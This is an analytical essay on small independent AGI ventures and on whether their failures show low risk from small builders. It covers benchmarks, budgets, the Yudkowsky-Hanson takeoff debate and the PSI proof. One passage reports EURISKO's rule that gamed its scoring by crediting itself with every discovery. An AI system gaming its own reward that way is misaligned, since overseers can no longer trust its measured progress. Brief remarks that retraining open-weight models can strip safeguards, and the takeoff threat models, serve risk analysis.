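By 2026 large language models had overtaken the small networks on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI and Small Models*, an anonymous online book, puts the best large models at 70% to 80%, while HRM and TRM remained in single digits. Large models at first scored very low on ARC-AGI-3. When it launched, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the highest score of four leading models, at 0.50%. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from some weeks later, reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

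That gap closed in September, when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the model that revived the dispute over whether AGI had arrived. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. With a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning state from one move to the next, Astra scored 99.9% and needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

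The standard score is better for comparing companies because every model gets the same simple interface. The 99.9% score is probably fairer for comparing models with people, who don't lose their train of thought after each move. Both results were expensive to produce. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 a game.

Astra's way of playing is also relevant to Ndea's theory. It wrote itself compact notes, in a kind of algebra, on the rules of each game. When ARC Prize also tested it with an outside partner's harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for particular games, such as a maze solver, and checked their predictions against what happened. This is close to what Chollet and Knoop had proposed, with a neural network finding programs that explain a new situation. But the network was a large language model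 from a frontier laboratory, and Ndea had expected such laboratories to treat program synthesis as only a small part of the answer.

### What a specialised model's score means

HRM's 40.3% is weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a person would be. A person who solves unfamiliar grid puzzles can probably learn many other new tasks, because the same mind does both. HRM learned a stored rule for each puzzle, and nothing in its training would help it hold a conversation or plan a journey. The training method is more general, since it also works on Sudoku and mazes, but each of these requires a new network. The method also needs adjusting between tasks, as the version of TRM that was best at Sudoku solved no mazes.

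Specialised help can raise a large model's score in the same misleading way. When researchers built a harness around a few ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Much of the 97.1% score reflected the researchers' understanding of the games.

Large models may have had special preparation too. The foundation argues in its paper that developers, deliberately or not, trained leading models on enough ARC-like puzzles to raise their scores on the first two versions. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although nobody had mentioned the code or the benchmark. Such preparation is harder for ARC-AGI-3 because 110 of its games are private and unlike the public ones, but developers could still train models on similar games.

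The case for Astra's generality is stronger mainly because it rests on more than one benchmark. The AGI Society also lists scores for the same model of 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer use. HRM and TRM have no comparable results and were not designed for such tests.

The small models are better evidence that cheap research can still produce useful ideas. Training TRM on ARC-AGI took four advanced chips about three days, which a small company or even a determined individual could manage. Sapient had published its code, and other researchers were testing and improving on HRM within months, whereas few people outside Cycorp ever built on Cyc. To show progress toward general ability, Sapient would need a single trained network that could use a few examples to solve a puzzle it had never seen, and then do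 the same with quite different kinds of task.

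## What the ventures have in common and where they differ

By late 2026, none of the main ventures had built general AI while independent. The table gives the highest known staff figure for each. Most of the money figures are capital raised, but Cyc's is its total cost and Aigo's is customer revenue.

| Venture | Years active | Peak staff | Money | Central idea | Best demonstrated result | What became of it |
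|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc (Cycorp) | 1984– | About 50 on average, perhaps 200 at most | $200 million | Common sense written by hand | Matched the median human on part of a chemistry exam | Sells business software |
| Singularity Institute | 2000– | Unknown | Small donations | A program that rewrites itself | None; never built | Turned to safety research |
| Webmind | 1998–2001 | 130 | Unknown | Many methods in one shared memory | A complete but very slow program | Closed |
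| OpenCog and SingularityNET | 2008– | Unknown | $36 million from tokens | Many methods in one shared memory | An agent that joins formal reasoning to a language model | Still building |
| Aigo and its predecessors | Early 2000s– | Unknown; 12 recently | Over $100 million | Learning and reasoning in one store of knowledge | No published scores | Returned to AGI work in 2024 |
| Numenta and the Thousand Brains Project | 2005– | About 20 | Total unknown; $2.7 million grant | Copying the neocortex | Recognised 93% of household objects in new rotations | Split into a company and a nonprofit |
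| Vicarious | 2010–22 | 30 to 50 | $250 million | Vision modelled on the brain | Solved two thirds of reCAPTCHAs after five examples per character | Sold to Alphabet |
| DeepMind before its sale | 2010–14 | About 50 | At least £2 million | Deep learning with reinforcement learning | Beat a human expert at three of seven Atari games | Sold to Google; now a frontier laboratory |
| GoodAI | 2014– | 20 to 30 researchers | At least $10 million | Skills learned in a suitable order | A memory system that improved GPT-4's score on GoodAI's own test | Makes games and drones |
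| Keen Technologies | 2022– | 6 researchers | $20 million | Learning from one stream of experience | A robot that learned six Atari games in real time | Continues without Sutton |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | 2024– | Just over 50 | $7 billion | Undisclosed research with very large compute | None public | Continues |
| Ndea | 2024– | 15 | Unknown | Neural networks that guide a search for programs | None public | Continues |
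| Sapient Intelligence | By 2025– | Unknown | Unknown | Small networks that repeat their calculations | Solved 40% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | Continues |

### What recurs

Most of the older ventures depended on one founder's theory, and the founder kept it for decades. Lenat worked on Cyc for 39 years. Goertzel has wanted to combine many methods since the 1990s, and Voss still follows a design he outlined in 2002. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) points out that most venture capitalists would long since have written off an investment like Cycorp or demanded Lenat's removal, but the company's employees owned all its stock. Before that, the consortium that paid for Cyc had asked for a report only once or twice a year. This freedom let Lenat be patient, but it also meant nobody could make him change course.

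Forecast dates moved later as the work went on. In 1989 Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha looked forward to a time around 2000 when nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc. In 2005 Lenat told MIT Technology Review that a much larger Cyc might one day underlie countless programs, but that this could easily take another two decades.

Most ventures that lasted more than a few years also turned to narrower products for income. Cycorp built "semantic maps" that let a client search several databases with one query. Novamente sold text analysis, Aigo sold call-centre software and Vicarious sold the work of factory robots. DeepMind avoided this by joining Google early. Keen and SSI have avoided it so far with investors' money, but both are young.

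Many of the best results come from tasks the ventures chose themselves. Vicarious designed the altered versions of Breakout on which its program beat DeepMind's method, and GoodAI wrote the memory test on which its agents did well. Carmack warns in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that researchers who build an environment to test a pet idea will inevitably make it easier to look good. Such results can still be real, but they are weak evidence of how the method would do on tasks someone else picked.

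Some of the ideas have outlasted the organisations. George is still developing Vicarious's vision model at DeepMind, now as a theory of the visual cortex. Even Cyc has defenders. Marcus wrote after Lenat's death that getting machines to represent and reason about common sense "still must be done". In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram (2023) called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", although he never managed to use it. He thought it had shown the need to go beyond logic alone.

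### What differs

The ventures vary widely in openness. Anyone can download OpenCog, Monty or Sapient's model, while SSI has published almost nothing. Cycorp kept its full program to itself but gave researchers a reduced version. Ken Forbus, a computer scientist at Northwestern University who used it, told MIT Technology Review in 2005 that its knowledge was neither perfect nor comprehensive, but broader than anything else available. Liu thinks Cycorp's secrecy and insularity made its lack of progress worse. Openness helped most in Sapient's case, because outsiders could examine the model and find out which parts mattered.

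Each venture's source of money influenced what it worked on. Cycorp's government work included a terrorism database with more than 200,000 assertions. SingularityNET's token buyers were paying for a marketplace as well as for AGI research. Rosa, who used his own money, could move GoodAI from one design to another without asking anyone.

Founders also disagreed about safety. Yudkowsky gave up his plan over safety concerns, and DeepMind's founders negotiated for an ethics board. Hawkins thinks a machine modelled only on the neocortex would have no dangerous drives, while Carmack thinks it is too early to know what safety work to do. In their 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found a group of companies that stated humanitarian goals and took an interest in safety, and a group of university projects that aimed at knowledge and did not work on safety.

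### Too little money and compute

Several founders blame a shortage of money, and most of the budgets were small compared with those of a frontier laboratory. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI spent about $490 million to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Epoch multiplied an estimated 246 million hours of chip time by a rental price of about $2 an hour. It based the number of hours largely on vague public statements by xAI, so the true cost could be quite different.

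A single training run is also only part of the cost, because a laboratory first tests ideas, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up only about 10% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research computing in 2025.

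| Venture | Budget | Ratio to the Grok 4 run ($490 million) | Ratio to Anthropic's research computing in 2025 ($4.1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Brains Project (grant only) | $2.7 million | 1 to 180 | 1 to 1,500 |
| GoodAI | $10 million | 1 to 49 | 1 to 410 |
| Keen Technologies | $20 million | 1 to 25 | 1 to 205 |
| SingularityNET | $36 million | 1 to 14 | 1 to 114 |
| Cyc | $200 million | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 21 |
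| Vicarious | $250 million | 1 to 2 | 1 to 16 |
| SSI | $7 billion | 14 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

The older budgets would be larger after adjusting for inflation, but they had to cover salaries and offices for years, while the two sums they are compared with cover only computing. The gap is also widening. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 each year. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, so Cyc's total cost over four decades was about what Anthropic spent in two days.

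DeepMind fits this explanation best. Its founders already had a productive method, and they made much faster progress once Google paid for chips and staff. Vicarious fits worst, because it raised about half of what the Grok 4 training run cost, and adding chips alone did not improve its methods.

The spending of two Chinese companies gives another reason to doubt that money was decisive. Denain and Wu report that MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million. These sums are similar to the entire budgets of Cyc and Vicarious, and they paid for language models that can do a far wider range of tasks than anything Cyc or Vicarious built. The Chinese companies had the advantage of better chips and could learn from the leading laboratories. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Even so, builders who know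 which method to use, as Cyc and Vicarious did not, can now make a fairly general system on a budget of this size.

### The wrong method

Cyc fits this explanation best. It grew to about three times the size at which Lenat had expected its learning to speed up, but still did not learn by itself. DeepMind fits worst, since much of the field adopted its methods.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) offers a general reason why methods like Cyc's fail. With a fixed amount of computing, researchers can improve a program only by adding human knowledge, which helps quickly and is satisfying. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. The added knowledge then tends to make the program more complicated and harder to scale. The largest gains eventually come from search and learning, general methods that can use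 almost any amount of computing.

Sutton draws this lesson from four fields. In chess, researchers tried to write down how experts understand the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on very deep search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed ones.

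Sutton would probably object to some of the brain-based designs too. He argues that researchers should stop trying to build in things such as space and objects, but Monty has three-dimensional coordinates built in, and Vicarious gave its Breakout program a list of objects. OpenCog is harder to classify because it combines hand-designed logic with search and learning.

A serious objection to Sutton's essay is that the winning methods also contain human ideas, and the essay doesn't explain how to recognise the right ones in advance. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector all over an image. This is useful because an edge looks much the same wherever it appears, and somebody had to build that knowledge in. Language models also fit his argument only partly. They improve with more computing, as he would predict, but they learn from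 text full of human discoveries, whereas he wanted AI that could make discoveries as people do.

A method can also be general and use a lot of computing without getting much better, like Cyc's general reasoner. Suppose a program has to find the right sequence of steps and has 50 options at each one. Every extra step multiplies the work by 50. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. At that rate, the time before the same budget could pay for one more step would be:

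ln 50 ÷ ln 1.49 = 9.8 years

Sutton can reply that learning should guide the search, as it did in Go. That is a good answer, but researchers still have to find a form of learning that works. His lesson is therefore strong evidence against writing down everything a mind needs to know, but much weaker evidence against Monty or Hyperon, which combine learning with a good deal of human design.

### No measurable target

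A wrong theory does less damage if a test exposes the mistake early. In a 1991 paper with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of programs that imitate human experts, Lenat argued that progress in AI depends on experiments that can prove researchers wrong. But Cycorp never entered Cyc in public benchmarks. In 2016 the computer scientist Ernest Davis suggested that the company could even design its own task, as long as Cyc did something impressive on it. He wrote that people asked what interesting things anyone had done with Cyc mostly had no answer.

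OpenCog fits this explanation best, because every version so far has been unfinished, which lets Goertzel discount poor results. Sapient fits worst, because its design soon got a good test. Outsiders used ARC-AGI to show that one part of the design mattered little, but the company kept that part at the centre of its plans.

A poorly chosen target can also mislead. EURISKO, the program Lenat wrote before Cyc, scored each of its rules of thumb on how valuable it was. Lenat eventually found that one new rule had quickly reached almost the highest possible score by listing itself as a discoverer of every promising idea the program came up with. DeepMind's Atari scores were a better target, because the same method had to work on seven games that other people had designed.

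### Paying work and lost talent

Of these ventures, Aigo most clearly lost time to paying work, since it later discarded the rules its staff had written for call centres. GoodAI is the hardest to explain this way, because it did not depend on clients and its own designs still never learned as broadly as Rosa had hoped.

A rough calculation suggests that commercial work cannot explain Cyc's failure either. In 1995 Lenat expected Cyc to start learning by itself within ten years. If clients took up half of the effort, as he later suggested, those ten years of work would have taken twenty. Cyc should then have started learning by itself by about 2015, but it still hadn't by about 2025.

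Small ventures are also vulnerable when people leave, though the research can continue elsewhere. Keen lost a third of its research team when Sutton and Javed left, but they are still pursuing similar ideas, as George did after the sale of Vicarious.

Most of the older ventures probably failed because they used the wrong method, and their founders kept going for so long partly because they had no good test of progress. Money matters most once a venture has a method that improves with more computing, as DeepMind did. Taking on paid work mainly delayed the ventures.

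### Were the methods ever tried at scale?

The founders' strongest reply is that nobody has properly tested most of their methods. Neural networks also looked unpromising for decades. Most researchers had given up on them by the end of the 1960s, and Lenat later called the hope that a large network would learn by itself a wish for a "free lunch". The networks that succeeded in the 2010s used many old ideas, but with far more data and much faster chips.

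Goertzel's Webmind failed to learn language from text alone. Anyone who rejected the approach because of that failure would have been wrong, since it later produced large language models.

This reply is weak for Cyc, which got a trial at the scale Lenat had asked for, and for Vicarious, which had plenty of money. It is more convincing for Monty and Hyperon, which are still at an early stage.

The comparison with neural networks also relies on hindsight. People remember neural networks because they eventually succeeded, but have forgotten most of the neglected methods that never worked. Being unpopular is therefore very weak evidence that a method will succeed. Neural networks were also useful long before they dominated the field. In the 1990s, banks used them to read handwritten cheques.

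Founders could test their claim without a frontier laboratory's budget. They could run their system several times, each time with ten times as much computing, on tasks that outsiders had chosen and kept secret. The important result would be how quickly the errors fell. Suppose a system fails 40% of the tasks with $10,000 of computing, and the goal is to reduce this to 10%. If each tenfold increase in computing halves the error rate, the goal requires two increases:

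$10,000 × 10² = $1 million

If each increase cuts the error rate by only a fifth, from 40% to 32% and so on, the goal requires about 6.2 increases:

$10,000 × 10^6.2 = about $16 billion

An investor could learn a lot from the first two or three runs, although later runs might not follow the same trend. The founders should also train an ordinary neural network with the same data and computing power, and switch off parts of their own system one at a time to see which ones help. If the new design improved faster than the network on several kinds of task, critics would have good reason to support a larger trial.

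A steady trend would not show whether founders who expect a sudden jump, as Goertzel does, are right. They would need to say in advance when the jump should come and accept its absence as evidence against their theories. Lenat did name such a point, which makes Cyc one of the few cases where a founder's theory failed a clear test.

AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence will also help show whether a lack of money held earlier ventures back, because they have unusual methods and about $1 billion each. If either overtakes the leading language models, it will be more plausible that some earlier ventures had good ideas but too little money. That explanation will be less convincing if both spend heavily and remain far behind, although neither company is testing the designs of Goertzel, Hawkins or Voss.

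## What the record says about the risk from small builders

The failures of Cyc, Webmind and other ventures are mainly evidence about how hard it is to invent general AI, which nearly all of them were trying to do. Inventing it before anyone else is much harder than copying a method that already works, and altering a finished model is easier still. The failures are therefore less reassuring about the risk that a small group could cause a catastrophe by copying or altering general AI that already exists.

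### Falling barriers

Yudkowsky, who gave up his own plan to build an AI, has long warned that dangerous technology keeps getting easier to build. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes his joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Nobody has measured such a trend, but even a slow fall in the threshold would greatly increase the number of people who could do it. If the threshold started at 160, which about one person in 32,000 reaches, it would fall to 140 after 30 years. About one person in 260 reaches 140, so about 120 times as many people could do it.

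Besides intelligence, someone building AGI may need thousands of chips, just as someone who understands nuclear physics still needs plutonium to build a bomb. Yudkowsky therefore also argues that, because graphics chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, groups with an ever smaller share of the world's computing power should become able to build AGI. If he is right, an agreement among the largest laboratories to hold back would only delay AGI.

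### Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson

Yudkowsky also thought that one small team could leap far ahead of everyone else. He defended this idea in 2008 against Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog to which they were the main contributors, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

Yudkowsky argued mainly that an AI able to improve its own design would also get better at making further improvements. He pointed out that human brains are built much like those of chimpanzees, yet only humans have science and cities. He thought a few good ideas might likewise separate an unimpressive program from one that could outdo the rest of the world, and that the change might take weeks or less.

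Hanson replied that economic growth had sped up dramatically only a few times in history, for example with farming and industry, and that the new methods then spread to many groups. He argued that most progress comes from many small innovations, which people copy, buy and steal from each other, so one team could leap ahead only by progressing faster than everyone else combined. Hanson also defended Cyc. He agreed with Lenat that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, in which case a clever design would not be enough.

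In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the disagreement more precise. He proposed that each side draw a curve of how much intelligence a mind gains from the effort it puts into improving itself, then compare the curves with evidence such as human evolution and the history of chess programs. For example, suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement raises its score on some test by 10 points. If each later round gains half as much as the one before, the total gain never exceeds 20 points, but if each gains 20% more, the first ten rounds add about 260 points.

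Events since 2008 have given some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple kind of neural network learned language, programming and mathematics, while Cyc's tens of millions of hand-written assertions did not lead to general intelligence. This fits Yudkowsky's view that a good general design matters more than hand-written knowledge. But the networks also needed enormous amounts of human writing and very large budgets, and several companies have stayed close to the front. That looks much more like the industry Hanson pictured than like one team leaving everyone else behind. The debate about self-improvement is still open, because laboratories have only recently begun to hand much of their research to AI.

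Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued with Yudkowsky about how fast AI would improve. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains why the speed matters. If AI improves gradually, people can test systems slightly below the human level, governments have time to get involved, and the outcome depends mainly on ordinary political and economic competition. If it improves suddenly, people will have little warning.

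### A brain in a box in a basement

Many safety researchers now think the success of large language models has made the small-team scenario very unlikely. Byrnes (2025) disagrees in *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects that language models will fall short of AGI and that a quite different method, closer to how the human brain works, will succeed.

Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple general learning method that nobody has discovered yet. He points out that all eight billion people have essentially the same brain design, which is simple enough to fit in the human genome. People used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the African savannah. Carmack makes a similar argument from the small size of the genome.

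Byrnes guesses that the new method could train an AGI on about one gaming graphics card. Elsewhere in the essay he says it would need a thousand times less computation than language models did in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4, from that period, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the new method would take about 2 × 10^22. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, advanced Nvidia chips that can each do roughly 10^15 operations a second:

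2 × 10^22 ÷ (10 × 10^15) = 2 × 10^6 seconds, or 23 days

At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price Epoch AI used for Grok 4, this would cost about $11,000. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the actual cost might be two or three times as high, but many individuals could still afford it.

Byrnes also expects the last stage to take very little work. He thinks that once the method does anything impressive, superintelligence would be 0 to 30 person-years of research away and would arrive within two years. A team of six, the size of Keen's research group before Sutton left, could do 30 person-years of work in five years. Byrnes contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

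Byrnes gives such a low figure because he thinks the two kinds of AI learn differently. A language model imitates human writing, which makes it useful early but, in his view, limits how far it can go. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. For most of its development it would be worse than existing language models, so few people would notice it. Byrnes thinks anything that could stop it from reaching superintelligence would probably have stopped it before it became useful.

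If Byrnes is right, we would expect the ventures' results to be modest even shortly before a breakthrough. This makes his theory hard to refute, much like Goertzel's claim that OpenCog's abilities would appear only when all its parts worked together. Byrnes has one piece of evidence that Goertzel's design lacks, because the brain shows that some such method exists. But that doesn't show that a small team can find it, and Byrnes notes that decades of work and billions of dollars have not been enough. He also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where they would be extremely profitable. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, but nobody had spent billions looking for either.

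A commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that weaker versions of the method would come first. These would waste a lot of computation, so they would first work on very large clusters of chips, perhaps combined with a language model. On this account, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with far more chips would have a system that automated much of AI research. The commenter also points out that the main ideas behind modern language models would fit in a 30-page guide, yet researchers took many years to turn them into today's models.

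This reply is persuasive if the new idea is public, since a large laboratory could then try it on far more chips than its inventors had. It is less persuasive if the inventors keep the idea secret, or if the laboratories ignore it once it is published. Byrnes expects researchers to publish early work, which would give the laboratories a good chance to notice it.

### The reassuring argument

The argument from the record has three premises:

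1. Many small ventures have tried to build general AI.
2. None of them succeeded.
3. Future small ventures will resemble them.

Therefore, the risk that a small venture builds dangerous general AI is low.

The first premise is true only in a loose sense. Many of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey were tiny or part-time, and universities and large companies ran others. Few of the small ones got far enough for anyone to test their central idea. A programmer working on a design at weekends counts as an attempt to build AGI, but his failure is much weaker evidence than that of Cyc's full-time team. The number of serious independent attempts is probably closer to the dozen or so best-documented ventures than to 72.

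The second premise was true of those ventures while they were independent, but it is less informative than it looks, because a successful venture is unlikely to stay small and a secret one may never be counted. The third premise is the weakest, because a small team in 2026 can use chips, software and trained models that Lenat and Goertzel did not have. Even if all three premises were true, a list of failures would not be enough to support the conclusion.

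### What 72 failures would prove

Suppose all 72 projects had been independent attempts by small ventures and every one had failed. These assumptions favor the argument, since the projects were still active when the survey counted them and included DeepMind and OpenAI. How likely would the next venture be to succeed?

The answer depends on a prior, which is a judgement of how likely each possible success rate was before the evidence came in. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After *n* failures and no successes, it gives:

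P(next venture succeeds) = 1/(n + 2)

For 72 failures, this is 1/74, or about 1.4%. But society faces a long series of ventures, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds matters more. The chance that another 72 ventures all fail is:

73/74 × 74/75 × 75/76 × … × 144/145 = 73/145 = 0.503

The past failures suggest that each new venture is likely to fail, but across 72 further attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 50%.

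Another common prior, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. It gives the next venture a 0.5/(n + 1) chance of success, or about 0.7%, and another 72 ventures a 29% chance of at least one success.

Someone might also start with even odds that small ventures can't build AGI, and use the uniform prior for the case in which they can. The 72 failures are certain if they can't, and have a 1 in 73 chance if they can. The odds that they can't therefore rise from even to 73 to 1, and both estimates fall sharply.

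| Prior | Chance for the next venture | Chance of at least one success in 72 more |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.4% | 50% |
| Jeffreys | 0.7% | 29% |
| Even odds that it is impossible, otherwise uniform | 0.02% | 0.7% |

The estimates differ so much because a run of failures is weak evidence for one small success rate over another. If each venture had a 10% chance of success, the probability of 72 failures in a row would be only 0.05% (0.9^72), so the record is strong evidence against a rate that high. But the probability is 48% at a 1% rate and 93% at a 0.1% rate, so the record is less than twice as likely at the lower rate. Over 72 more ventures, however, the chance of at least one success is 52% at a 1% rate and only 7% at a 0.1% rate.

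The uniform and Jeffreys priors both imply that the first attempt had a 50% chance of success before it began, which nobody familiar with AI in 1984 should have believed. The 50% and 29% figures are therefore probably too high, but we can't tell by how much from the failures alone.

The projects were also far from independent trials. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many shared staff, had the same parent organisation or worked together. If two ventures rely on the same mistaken idea, the second failure adds little evidence to the first. If the 72 projects amounted to only ten separate attempts, the uniform prior would give the next separate attempt a 1/12 chance of success, or 8%. Shared ideas could also make successes cluster, since one discovery might quickly spread to several ventures.

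### Successes that grew and ventures nobody saw

DeepMind is no longer a small venture. If promising ventures usually grow or sell to larger companies, a list of small ventures will contain mostly failures, even if small teams often have the best ideas. The reassuring argument could then be true almost by definition.

The growth is still somewhat reassuring, because if anyone who wants to build AGI needs a large company's money and chips, as DeepMind did, the dangerous stage of the work will happen at a large organisation, which governments can find and inspect. That reassurance would not apply to the method Byrnes expects, because inventors who could train AGI for $11,000 would have much less reason to sell their company or explain their work to investors.

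Secret projects are harder to assess. Founders announce that they are building AGI because they want money, staff or attention. Someone planning to use it for harm would probably avoid attention. The known ventures are therefore a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, even if they show reasonably well what ambitious founders can achieve.

The fact that no venture has built an AI that killed everyone is weak evidence that the risk was low, because nobody would be left to study the record if one had. None of the well-documented ventures came close on its own to a partial success, such as a program that could learn most ordinary jobs. This is better evidence, because people would have survived to see such a success.

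### Cheaper computing and AI researchers

At the rate Epoch AI estimates, AI chip performance per dollar grows about 54-fold in ten years (1.49^10). Grok 4's $490 million training run would then cost about $9 million, less than half of what Carmack raised for Keen. Better algorithms could lower the price further. The large laboratories would have better systems by then, but a weaker system can still be dangerous unless stronger systems or other defences can stop it.

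Small builders can also start with someone else's model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable computers can run or alter it. The older ventures had to create almost all their systems' abilities themselves. GoodAI and Goertzel's group now use language models for many of the abilities their own designs never acquired.

AI systems that do research could change conditions even more. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes how AI that builds better AI would create feedback loops. One loop works by improving software, so it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. A small venture with access to such a system could do the work of a much larger staff, and Byrnes's 30 person-years might take only weeks.

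Large laboratories would also benefit from automated research, probably more than small teams would, because they use their best models before anyone else and have the chips to run many more copies. Automated research makes small teams much more capable, but it doesn't necessarily help them overtake the leaders. It would still help a team that only needs to reach a dangerous level of ability.

### What Physical Superintelligence built and what it borrowed

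Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a start-up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows how much a small team can now do with a large laboratory's model. Matt Pines, Alex Klokus and Alexander Wissner-Gross launched the company on 1 September 2026. PSI's *Introducing Physical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a physics laboratory staffed by "virtual physicists" that would discover new laws of nature. Two months later, PSI announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since the late 2000s.

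The conjecture is about how often a computer has to read its input. Suppose a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question about a long random string of bits after reading it *T* times. Its chance of answering yes is then a polynomial in those bits, of degree *d*, which is at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that if the polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one bit has a substantial influence on it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that an ordinary computer can then read that bit, find the next influential one, and continue until the value hardly varies. PSI's proof guarantees a bit with an influence of roughly 1/*d*^6. A quantum computer therefore can't answer such questions with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer on most random strings.

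According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company ran its own research system on its own infrastructure. The system used many copies of an Anthropic model not available to the public. It had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. The system later improved the result twice. The proof built on earlier human work, and four researchers at Stanford had settled an important special case in August.

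凤凰网科技's *Anthropic未发布模型参与研究，实验室称3天证明量子计算重要猜想* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof. David Turturean, the employee who developed the research system, reviewed the paper and took responsibility for it.

PSI contributed the research system, the computers and the choice of problem. The model came from Anthropic, which had trained it at far greater expense. Aaronson doesn't know how much the research system contributed compared with the model. He assumed OpenAI had tried the conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from a large set of results OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. PSI may have succeeded because of its research system, or because Anthropic's model was better at this problem than OpenAI's.

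Two experiments would help separate these contributions. Researchers could give the same Anthropic model the same problem and computing budget, with only a simple program to run it. They could also connect PSI's system to an open-weight model. If the Anthropic model also succeeded with the simple program, and the open-weight model failed with PSI's system, most of the credit would belong to the Anthropic model.

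PSI is therefore weak evidence that a small team can build a powerful AI, but strong evidence that it can do important research with one. It also shows that a small team with access to a frontier model can do more than its headcount and money suggest. The laboratory that provides the model keeps some control over its use. Anthropic can refuse a customer or withdraw a model, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

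Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would remain ordinary tools for human researchers and not become researchers themselves. The proof is good evidence against this. His view that AGI needs a new method could still be right, but the proof makes it more likely that a language model could help someone find one. In that case, a laboratory with many copies of the model has a better chance of finding it than a team with a few.

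### Inventing, copying and modifying

The record is most relevant to the risk that a small builder invents AGI before anyone else. Decades of attempts, some with large budgets, produced no general AI, and frontier laboratories now have far more money, chips and automated researchers. Under the looser definitions of AGI, these laboratories have already built it. A small team could still be first to build a much more capable system by a cheaper route, as Byrnes expects. That seems unlikely, but the record is weakest as evidence against it because such a method might show little promise until late in its development.

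Copying AGI after someone else has shown how to build it is a different task from building it first. Most of the older ventures lacked a method that worked, which is the main thing a copier can learn from others. Jolicoeur-Martineau cheaply improved on Sapient's small model once its code was public, and MiniMax and Z.ai built language models for far less than the leading laboratories spend. Hobbyists still can't afford budgets like those of MiniMax and Z.ai, but we can't tell from Cyc's failure how long cost will remain a barrier.

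If Byrnes is right about the next method, the barrier to small builders could disappear almost at once. He estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Inspecting large data centres would then do little to stop them. If AGI still requires very large clusters, a small builder would have to wait years for prices to fall, and governments could track the chips.

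A small group can modify a released model without a new theory or a large training run. A relatively short round of extra training can change how an open-weight model behaves, and may remove the safeguards its developer added. The group could also connect the model to other software so that it can carry out longer tasks. What the group could achieve would depend mainly on the model's existing abilities. The failures of the independent ventures are irrelevant to this risk, because hardly any of them were trying to modify a released model.

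The reassuring argument is thus fairly good on invention but poor on the risk from small builders as a whole. As more capable models and methods spread, copying and modification probably account for more of that risk. Both depend heavily on what the large developers publish, release and fail to keep secret.

### Would small builders be careful?

The ventures' stated views give only modest grounds for confidence. Only a quarter of the projects in the 2020 survey were known to be working on safety. Fitzgerald and colleagues worried that corporate projects, which were growing in number, might put profit ahead of safety. About half of the projects published their code, which lets outsiders find mistakes but also lets people who care less about safety use it. But most projects said they wanted to benefit humanity, and the many connections between them could make it easier to agree on precautions.

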